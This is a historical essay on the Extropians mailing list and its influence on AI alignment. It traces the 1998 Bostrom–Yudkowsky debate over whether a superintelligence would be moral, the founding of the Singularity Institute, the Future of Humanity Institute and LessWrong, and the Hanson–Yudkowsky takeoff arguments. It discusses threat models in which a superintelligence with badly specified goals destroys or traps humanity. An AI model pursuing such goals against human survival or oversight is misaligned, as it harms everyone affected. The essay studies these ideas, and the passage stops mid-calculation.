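# The Extropians mailing list and its legacy in AI alignment and existential risk

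## The mailing list and its 1998 argument about an AI's values

The Extropians list was an email forum, started in 1991, for the Extropy Institute and the circle around it. Most contributors were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg all argued on the list before they helped build the organisations and websites where the study of AI alignment and existential risk took shape. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

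The name "Extropy" is older than the mailing list. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and the Institute's *Media & PR* page defines it as a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. The list started after the magazine but before the Institute. In a post on 8 May 2001, More confirmed that Perry Metzger, once a very prolific contributor, had started it, and pointed readers to the 1991 entry in the Institute's history.

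More's principles for the movement were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. "Spontaneous order" is a libertarian term for the order that markets reach with nobody in charge, and Bostrom recalls that More later replaced it with "open society". In *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's (1995) cover story on the group for the *Observer*, More said that private ownership of the oceans and the air would deal with pollution better than leaving them as commons. McClellan also reported that members had a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a special handshake, and that they tended to take hopeful new names, as More, born Max O'Connor, had done.

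McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members of the Institute, which More ran from an upstairs room in his apartment, and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. He thought the list was the Extropians' real meeting place. The surviving archive averages about 45 messages a day, but traffic varied a great deal. James Wilson forwarded a statistics message in June 1994 because the list had gone so quiet. It showed 24 messages from 21 posters in a week.

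### Who wrote there, and what survives

Bostrom remembers Sandberg, Hanson, Alexander Chislenko and Hal Finney as among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. Surviving posts show that Bostrom himself, Yudkowsky, More and many people who never became well known also took part. Two later membership lists name other people, but neither separates those who argued on the mailing list regularly from those who subscribed or had some looser tie to the group. Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the Extropians*, counts the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the "prominent members". A list from Wikipedia, which Boyd Kane reproduces in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange of WikiLeaks. Drexler and Minsky certainly influenced what Extropians thought, since Bostrom's papers of the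 period cite both, but they could have done so without ever posting to the mailing list.

Kane, who built a searchable version of the older archive, found about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. They cover Mars, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology, morality, AI and politics. With the successor list, extropy-chat, his collection contains 256,000 messages over twenty years, although one of his readers noticed a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. Bostrom, who is not a neutral judge, calls the quality of such lists "varied (putting it mildly)" but thinks the best conversations were well ahead of anything in print.

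The list's first five years are missing from the archive, and accounts of why don't quite agree. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, another member, told Yudkowsky that the list had once been open only to paying members, that its rules had forbidden copying posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, writes instead that posts from before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers, which suggests that copies of some of them exist. Muehlhauser gathered the posts from 1998 onward. When the list member Wei Dai put up a mirror of the same archive, he found that it also held posts from 1996 and 1997. Anyone crediting the list with an idea from 1991 to 1995 therefore has to rely on memory, the magazine, or stray messages forwarded elsewhere. The argument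 about an AI's values took place in 1998, a year for which the archive is well preserved.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

That argument took two ideas for granted. One was superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom posted a definition of this kind to the list on 4 August 1998. It covered scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and left open whether the mind ran on a digital computer, an augmented human brain or something else. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, a 1997 paper he revised in 1998, he put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50 per cent.

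Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the name "singularity" to the change that would follow. In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) compared it to the rise of human life on Earth and said that the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. He expected the means to create them to exist within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. The best-known mechanism dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. List members argued in September 1998 about how sudden the change would be, and in December about what a superintelligence would want.

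### The exchange of December 1998

Bostrom was twenty-five and at the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky was nineteen and wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible.

His case began with a distrust of human wants. On 2 December 1998 Yudkowsky told another member, Paul Hughes, that the human goal system was a leftover from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's purposes rather than anyone's own. Even the wish to survive was a set of "genetic puppet strings". He wanted a goal that followed from logic alone, and the next day he set out a derivation. In slightly tidier notation than his, it goes like this. Either nothing has any value or at least one thing does. Let p be the probability that something does, and let V(a) be the value of an action a if so. The expected value of a is then

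p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a)

Since p multiplies every option equally, it cannot change which option is best, so we may as well act as if something matters. Nobody knows what that something is. A superintelligence would have the best chance of finding out, and Yudkowsky thought it would then act on what it found. Creating one is therefore the best option.

All of this assumes that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and that no human yet knows them. Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved the first assumption. When Finney asked whether objective morality existed, Yudkowsky replied on 4 December that the only honest answer was "I don't know", and that he hoped a superintelligence could settle the question.

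Bostrom disputed the claim of moral ignorance that same morning. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could list many more such truths. If even a few were granted, the conclusion no longer followed, because one of them may be that people now alive should have the chance to survive into the new world. If postponing the singularity by one year would greatly raise everybody's odds of living through it, he argued, then waiting would be the right thing to do. He was willing to grant that our attachment to our own survival is an accident of evolution, but replied that the laws of physics could also be called arbitrary and would be no less real.

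Yudkowsky answered about three hours later. He would say only that the torture was, with at least 90 per cent probability, not right, though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. On survival, he argued that if letting living people survive really is moral, the superintelligences will see that and be bound by it, and that otherwise they won't be and shouldn't be. Humans therefore gain nothing by imposing their own guesses. He also noticed the case this argument leaves out, in which the superintelligences are not bound by morality at all. He wrote that this would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

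Yudkowsky wrote to Hughes the same day that he put the probability that the singularity was a good thing at 98 per cent, and the probability that human awareness was a good thing at 40 per cent. He said he had no plan to exterminate anyone, but that he would defer to a superintelligence's judgement even if he knew that the result would be human death.

Yudkowsky also rejected the year's delay, and he used existential risk to argue for going faster. He told Bostrom that he did not much mind when the singularity came, so long as it came in the next thousand years or so, but he was in a hurry because humanity might wipe itself out first. Two days earlier, he had told Hughes that as technology improves, destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology could do it. He added that any group big enough to do the research for a safe, controlled transition would be big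 enough to include someone who cheated. On this argument, delay removes none of the dangers and gives them more years in which to occur.

Bostrom's next message addressed the case that Yudkowsky had set aside. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December, Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind ought to be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it would be motivated to act on this was another question. He therefore argued that designers should build in strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that puts great value on human survival.

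Yudkowsky replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He thought designers should program an AI to look for correct answers and leave the answers open. He objected to built-in values partly because they were hard to word. A machine told to value human survival would need a definition of "human", and if that definition were slightly too rigid, people might live on for billions of years, forbidden to change themselves or even to relieve their boredom, "endlessly screaming". He would prefer a quick death. His deeper objection was that errors in the starting point tend to cancel out in an AI that is reasoning its way towards the truth, but can build up unpredictably in one that extends values somebody typed in. He gave such "coercions" a 1 per cent chance of producing paradise where the alternative was extermination. He thought the plan would also need lasting constraints on humans unless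 it banned intelligence enhancement altogether, and that these constraints would cut the chance by a further factor of a hundred. He called the singularity a "three-billion-ton truck" and said people who tried to slow it down would only get run over. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

Bostrom replied on 7 December, proposing that designers define a moral system that places great value on our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The wording worried him less than it worried Yudkowsky, because a superintelligence would be able to work out how people had intended the system to apply to particular cases. Designers could also add safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He conceded that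 if they got it wrong anyway, "possibly we're fucked." He proposed climbing aboard the truck early, while it was still slow, and getting into the driver's seat.

Bostrom also had an argument for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's doubts about human values. He argued that sparing some inefficient humans would take only a small share of the universe's resources, whereas if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be a catastrophe. He found the question of how to control a superintelligence interesting and hoped to write a paper on it over the Christmas holiday. The next day he replied to John Clark, who thought that nobody could outsmart a vastly superior mind by hardwiring its actions. Bostrom wrote that the trick was to choose its values so that it "wouldn't *want* to hurt us".

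Bostrom was closer to right on the main point, but his plan was incomplete. Understanding what its makers meant would not make a superintelligence safe unless it also cared what they meant, as his own distinction between recognising the good and being moved by it implies. A machine could know that its definition of "human" was a mistake and still enforce it. The plan therefore depended on its second step, the strong desire, and Bostrom offered no method for producing one. Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario was a fair description of what a badly specified goal might do, but his remedy had the same gap. An AI that looks for correct moral answers and then obeys them must already want to obey them, and he too left open how somebody would give it that desire.

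### From the exchange to the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom later called his position the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Much of it is already in the December posts, where he distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it and concluded that safety depends on which values designers choose. He made a related point in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, warning against assuming that the laws of human motivation carry over to superintelligences. The posts lack the thesis's generality. His evidence in 1998 was that clever people can be wicked, which shows only that intelligence within the human range doesn't guarantee goodness, not that a superintelligence could have a goal no human has ever had.

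He went part of the way there two months later, when the argument resumed. On 24 February 1999 Yudkowsky defended his claim that posthumans would find their own goals by a line of logic "totally independent of what goals they start with". Bostrom replied the next day with two objections. First, if we know nothing about objective values, searching for them might itself be horribly bad, so the argument gives us no reason to search. (In the notation above, p cancels but the sign of V does not.) Second, and more radically, he argued that an agent is rational if it chooses the actions that best serve its present preferences, whatever they are. A person who most wants to spend his life playing the video game Duke Nukem is not irrational for doing so. On this view, reason alone would not lead a mind to abandon its goals.

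In the same month, Bostrom distinguished goals from emotions. He argued that a cold but shrewd military commander can do without feelings but must still know what outcome he wants, as must any intelligent agent. Yudkowsky thought goals were "entirely unnecessary", so the superintelligences he imagined paid little attention to the goals they started with. His view changed gradually. On 24 March 1999 he wrote that his design for an AI's goals no longer depended on the idea of objective morality, and in 2000 he wrote that he now believed designers could give an AI default goals, which he had not believed two years earlier.

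## The organisations and websites that list members founded

Yudkowsky announced his own mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), posted on 5 April, twelve days after he wrote that his AI design no longer depended on objective morality. He told the Extropians that their list was the "original parent" of the new one, whose members would try to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He repeated three common complaints about the Extropians list: people there talked too little about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were bad.

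He meant the Singularitarian list to be small, practical and closed, and he vetted applicants himself. Because the movement had more talent than money, he was ready to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. The charter ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, except for brief objections to specific plans, and sent people who wanted to discuss these subjects back to the Extropians. Bostrom's question from the previous December about what a superintelligence should value was therefore off topic, although the list's members were the people who most wanted to build one.

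### The Singularity Institute

On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky told the Extropians how open-source AI development could start an AI industry and lead to the singularity, with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* itself proposed an institution to do the work. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on his SL4 mailing list to 6 February that year.

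SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. A member who joined the Extropians in the late 1990s recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already knew. SL4 split off from the Extropians for those who could. Members discussed ethics again there, and often argued about whether AI would be safe or dangerous by default. On 3 May 2002 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel were debating whether an AI's highest goal would stay stable. Goertzel doubted that anyone could settle this from first principles, and compared the arguments to those people made about the weather before they knew about chaos.

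The institution came out of an in-person gathering called "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity", held in May 2000 by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. The gathering drew on a wider circle than the mailing list. Its programme included Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who had recently argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up its most dangerous technologies.

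Yudkowsky belonged to both the Extropy Institute and Foresight. On 18 May, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, he told the Extropians that he would take his new paper to the gathering if he could print it. The paper was about building a "seed AI", his term for an AI designed to improve itself repeatedly. He announced it with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." At the gathering he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation, and on 27 July the three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

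Atkins funded the Singularity Institute at first, so his connection to the Extropians matters. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an anonymous encyclopedia-style entry, says that he and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians' chat list. The entry is weak evidence, and it dates the founding five days earlier than the *Timeline* does, but Atkins was certainly posting to the list by September.

The new institute aimed to build a superintelligence and was not a safety organisation in the present sense. Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked whether it would do research on the coming singularity and ways to deal with it, or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins quoted this reply to the list on 3 September 2000. When the institute became a tax-exempt charity, it announced through the Foresight Institute that its long-term purpose was to design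 and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. By then it was also urging other AI projects to adopt "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI designed to be reliably good for humans.

Yudkowsky set out what that would require in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), part of which answers the objection about badly worded values that he had raised with Bostrom in 1998. In the new design, the AI treats the goals in its memory as an approximation to something outside itself that its programmers were trying to convey, and it treats what they tell it later as evidence about where the approximation is wrong. The AI's other goals all derive from this top-level goal, and several layers of checks look for mistakes. This was a better answer than either man had in 1998, but nobody had a machine to test it on. Drexler and Goertzel both praised the work, though it cited hardly any of the existing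 literature on AI, philosophy or psychology.

The Singularity Institute remained short of money for years. In May 2004 it appealed in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, for major donors to match a $10,000 grant for Yudkowsky's research. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave $100,000 in February 2006, and the institute began its annual Singularity Summit the same year. Thiel may have posted to the Extropians list or SL4, but he had made his fortune elsewhere, and the list's members had complained of lacking this kind of wealth. The list contributed Yudkowsky, most of the ideas he started from, and probably Atkins.

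### How Yudkowsky came to think AI dangerous

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in September 2008. He dates the first doubts about his optimism towards technology to 1997 or 1998. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls a debate over whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence, in which some people trusted in unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond can't withstand a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He doesn't name the forum, though the Extropians list would fit. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology and that he should therefore hurry, which he had already planned to do.

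Yudkowsky's doubt about AI itself came in 2000 and looked minor. His 1998 argument had set aside the possibility that nothing has any value. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he describes realising that some people might prefer not to be killed even if nothing had value, and so would have a reason to oppose his project and back one that respected their wishes. Atkins was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins would object to if he understood it. He therefore started to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI. He now thinks that his reasons hardly mattered, and that the important thing was working on the problem in technical detail for the first time.

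He still hadn't given up the old plan. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says that in 2001 Friendly AI was only a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless. Having that contingency plan let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without rethinking. He dropped the idea of an open-source crash programme, but the institute still planned to start coding as soon as it could afford to.

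The break came in 2002, prompted by a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. He had been writing about human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. For the story, he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur, along with whatever had to happen first. It had no mind and did not evolve, but like intelligence and natural selection, it restricted the future to a narrow part of what was possible. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he calls anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this sort has a model that connects possible actions with their outcomes, and a utility function that scores those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the world toward different outcomes.

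No part of that machinery checks whether the goal is a good one. Yudkowsky later saw that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity to no purpose and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run", presumably because a machine looking for an unknown purpose has reason to stockpile whatever would be useful for any purpose. He had also come to think that only a very small fraction of possible designs would have good results, so builders who don't know how to find one should expect to fail. This makes AI dangerous by default, even when nobody involved is malicious. He writes "I knew I had to stop" in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, which dates the realisation to late 2002.

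In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky traces his original mistake to an assumption he had never stated, that an argument which would compel any mind must be the same thing people mean by "right". Bostrom had challenged nearly the same assumption on the list in December 1998, but none of these essays mentions him. By his own account, Yudkowsky reconsidered because of his scruples about a donor and the plot of a story, after a direct objection on the list had failed to change his mind. His account should be treated with some caution, because he says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he can't stand reading his old writing and isn't sure what order things happened in, or even in which year. His posts from 1999 and 2000 do show the slow retreat he describes, but he may also have forgotten what he took from the old arguments.

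The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As of 2026, it argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone, and that governments should agree to halt its development.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom took a more conventional route, through a university. By 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin was planning to fund research at Oxford on the future. Martin had made his money in information technology and become a futurist, and Bostrom already knew him slightly. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office.

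In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough recounts the institute's folklore that Oxford seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner for donors. Ough's fuller account, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), adds that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few people to work for three years at what Bostrom named the Future of Humanity Institute.

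The institute's funding and its support within Oxford did not depend on a mailing list. Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, wrote the institute's history when it closed. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". By his figures, Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60 per cent of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin supplied 20 per cent, and private donors gave the rest. Sandberg also credits the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded at Oxford in 2003, which shared its offices with the institute and sheltered it for years.

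The list affected whom Bostrom hired and invited. He and Sandberg were both Swedish Extropians, and for a time they lodged in the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's house. Sandberg still had to pass an interview with the philosophy faculty, where he explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design websites. Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler, whom Ough also calls an Extropian, joined the staff. Yudkowsky had no degree or academic post, but he spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and later wrote a paper with Bostrom. Ough, who says the two often corresponded in their Extropian days, sees that paper as the moment Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

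Any Extropian would have recognised the institute's early subjects, but Bostrom and his colleagues treated them in a form that a funding body could accept. The first big project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money and studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. Oxford worked on improving cognition. In 2007 the institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail for it to run there. Extropians had called this "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it the next year.

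With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, the institute could not choose its subjects freely. Sandberg remembers strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. He also recalls that the staff did some research mainly to pay the bills. They regarded ENHANCE partly as cover. As long as they delivered what the grant required, they could spend the rest of their time on questions that interested them more.

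Risk from AI was one of those questions, and the institute's members had talked about it for years, but it wasn't central to their academic research until around 2010. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest. The institute held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind. In 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. Bostrom's chapter came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller.

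Twelve years passed between Bostrom's promise, in December 1998, to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence and his institute's first conference devoted to AI. The path from the Extropians to Oxford's work on AI safety was therefore indirect. Bostrom was worried about superintelligence early, but he first needed a salaried post, a donor and colleagues, and he secured them mostly through work on other subjects.

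The institute received larger grants after the book. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared its aims, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about forty. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", while Ough also reports complaints, some from former staff, that the institute was uncooperative and that Bostrom neglected its relations with the university. In January 2023 an offensive email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in the 1990s became public. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

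### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2006, while working on enhancement, the Oxford institute started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, which Sandberg lists under outreach. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had known each other through the Extropians for about ten years, became its main authors. In 2008 they debated on the blog how fast an AI might improve itself.

Yudkowsky posted essays almost every day on subjects including probability, the meaning of words, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. They later became known as the Sequences. He still thought self-improving AI was the best way to protect humanity's future, but he had spent years trying to get other people to help, with little success. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written by a member, describes the same problem. Many people on SL4 accepted that AI would be dangerous but still couldn't contribute, which the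 member blames more on bad reasoning habits than on a lack of intelligence. Yudkowsky once became so frustrated with this member's attempts at probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

In the essays, Yudkowsky taught much that he had not learned from the Extropians list. In *Raised in Technophilia* he says that in 1998 he had "no Bayes or Kahneman at all". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Amos Tversky, documented many of the systematic errors in human judgement, and the blog took its name and much of its subject matter from his work. The list had given Yudkowsky plenty of practice in argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he thinks this did him some harm, because he became good at refuting other people's positions and never applied the same skill to his own.

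With the blog, he also reversed his policy towards newcomers. The 1999 charter of the Singularitarian list said the list was not meant to introduce anyone to advanced technology, and told members to treat posts as semi-confidential unless someone marked them public. On the blog he wrote for strangers, defining his terms and linking each essay to the earlier ones it relied on. A reader who found the argument about AI could trace it back to its premises, which was nearly impossible in an email archive where most messages reply to other messages.

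The new readers could reply whether or not they had any connection to Yudkowsky, and they often disagreed with him. Under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected that trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably mean missing important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project would lose the race. Another reader answered that there was no point in being first to a bad outcome. A third suggested that the blog was Yudkowsky's own project for enhancing human intelligence, but a fourth said Yudkowsky had already denied this. Yudkowsky already knew of Legg's work and had cited his collection of 71 definitions of intelligence five days before.

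LessWrong opened in 2009 as a community site, starting with Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias, which later became Hanson's personal blog. Any member could publish there, and readers voted on what they read. SL4 had faded after a couple of years, as had the chat channel many of its members moved to. The old member remembers a lull, then Overcoming Bias, and then new people arriving through LessWrong while he was busy with other things. Yudkowsky's novel-length *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* brought in more people, many of whom had presumably never heard of the Extropians.

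The site also produced research on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky began posting about problems in the field in 2009 because he thought a Friendly AI would need a better theory than the standard ones. Readers worked on the problems in public, and their discussions led to a workshop and then a specialised mailing list. Wei Dai, another former Extropian, proposed one of the main theories from this work. By then he was one contributor among many, and most people who took up his idea knew him from LessWrong.

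## The 1998 exchange behind the 2008 Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

By 1998 Hanson thought that discussions of the singularity never stayed on one version of the idea long enough to test it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including I. J. Good, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson as well as list regulars. Thirteen did, among them More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, and Vinge responded to them. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

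More was sure that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make anyone much cleverer. He also thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Bostrom's comment is more relevant to his later argument with Yudkowsky about an AI's values. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. That is very nearly the general form of the orthogonality thesis, which his December posts don't state.

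Hanson questioned Vinge's timing. On 7 September he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world within a billion years, but Vinge expected the transformation to take only a few years. Hanson understood Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth rates had risen greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster without much effect on growth. Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson answered that even if growth came to follow computer power, the economy would double perhaps every two years, which might still be slower than Vinge expected.

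On 16 September Vinge divided the possibilities into no singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. In a hard takeoff, later nicknamed "foom", one AI system improves itself very quickly from modest ability to overwhelming superiority. Vinge would have bet on a very hard one. He thought the next most likely outcome was that programmers would never learn to manage complex software and nothing would happen. Hanson gave up on him, concluding that Vinge used "singularity" to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky had a more detailed argument, but Hanson had been trying to keep it out of the discussion because its assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's.

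### Snaps and bottlenecks

Yudkowsky (1998) wrote *Human AI to superhuman* in reply to More. His argument relates power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing speed available to an AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence lets the AI improve its own code, which raises its efficiency. At the "Transcend Point", as he called it, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large. An AI past that point keeps improving itself until it reaches another limit, while one below it stalls until its programmers improve it or it gets more hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that the main bottleneck would be the AI's understanding of its own architecture, and that once past it the AI would overtake humans without stopping. If it did get stuck at the human level, he expected it to break out within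 ten years.

Hanson asked the next day where these conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. People have been improving their own abilities for a very long time, and he drew three lessons from this. They make the big easy improvements first, so the rest are harder, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. The whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. Since big easy improvements are very rare, most growth comes from accumulating small ones. He saw no reason why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of big easy improvements.

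An hour later Yudkowsky replied that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligence for comparison. Evolution optimised human beings, which is A improved by B, whereas a seed AI would be C improved by C. He thought this process was inherently unbalanced. Each gain is either large enough to sustain the next or it isn't, so "either the going is easy or the going is very hard", and progress comes in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He still cited some history. He said that the rise of the Cro-Magnons, an early population of modern humans, had been a sharp event, and that AI research had consisted of many failures and a few big wins, including neural networks and EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that could improve its own rules of thumb.

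Hanson pointed out on 10 September that these were analogies too, and proposed a test. If half a dozen insights account for most of the progress in AI, they should fit on a page, and anybody who understands the page should be nearly as good as an expert. But people need years of reading and practice to become experts, which suggests a great many small insights. Lenat had decided after EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and had moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering knowledge piece by piece. The Cro-Magnon population did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. Hanson found sharp changes in growth rates in human history, but not in levels. If an economy's doubling time falls from twenty years to one, it grows much faster, but its wealth does not jump a hundredfold overnight.

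Yudkowsky replied that evening that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed. He stated his five big insights in one sentence each, adding that a short statement can take years to understand, as with general relativity. He also expressed the difference between a seed AI and everything else as an equation, y′ = P(y), in which the rate of improvement depends on the AI's current level.

The equation alone doesn't settle how fast the AI's ability would grow, because that depends on the shape of P. If P(y) is proportional to y, growth is exponential, as economic growth roughly is already. If it is proportional to y², the AI's ability becomes infinite in a finite time, and if it is proportional to the square root of y, growth is slower than exponential. Hanson's point about easy improvements was in effect a claim about this shape. Yudkowsky said he would bet all his possessions that a real AI would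 not follow the equation, and that his forecast came instead from his model of the AI's design.

By this stage they were arguing about what could count as evidence. Yudkowsky thought that "battling analogies" could never settle anything and that people should debate the behaviour of specific designs. Hanson listed ten growth processes, including the growth of cities and the domestication of animals, and asked which Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and what could support his theory if he accepted none.

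On 18 September Hanson also asked for units. He said that "a billion times a human's raw power" meant little to him, since machines were already that much faster at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn, and giving the timescale as a rate of economic growth. Yudkowsky had written that he neither knew nor cared about economic growth, and that the good reasons for his view were accessible only through technical knowledge. Hanson replied that his own technical background was sufficient, and asked why he couldn't find any published analysis in favour of explosive growth.

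Hanson was right to insist on units, and a designer's picture of an unbuilt machine is poor evidence of how it will behave. But Hanson's demand for precedents favored his side of the argument, since the first AI able to redesign itself would have no precedent.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Yudkowsky gave numbers for one part of his case, an argument about hardware that, by his own later account, he had published in early 1996. He used it on the list that November, after Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement.

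Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that the researchers who bring this about are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so on these assumptions, Yudkowsky wrote, computer power goes to infinity four years after the researchers reach human equivalence. Hanson replied in two lines that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it doubles every two subjective years.

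Hanson (1998) gave his reasons that September in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and that doubling times for computer hardware had not shortened to match. He believed they had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. If the number of researchers doubled the following year, he would not expect the doubling time to halve.

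An example that neither man used shows how much depends on this. Let each doubling need r times as much research as the one before. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last. For any r below 2, the total is

2 + 2(r/2) + 2(r/2)² + … = 4/(2 − r) years

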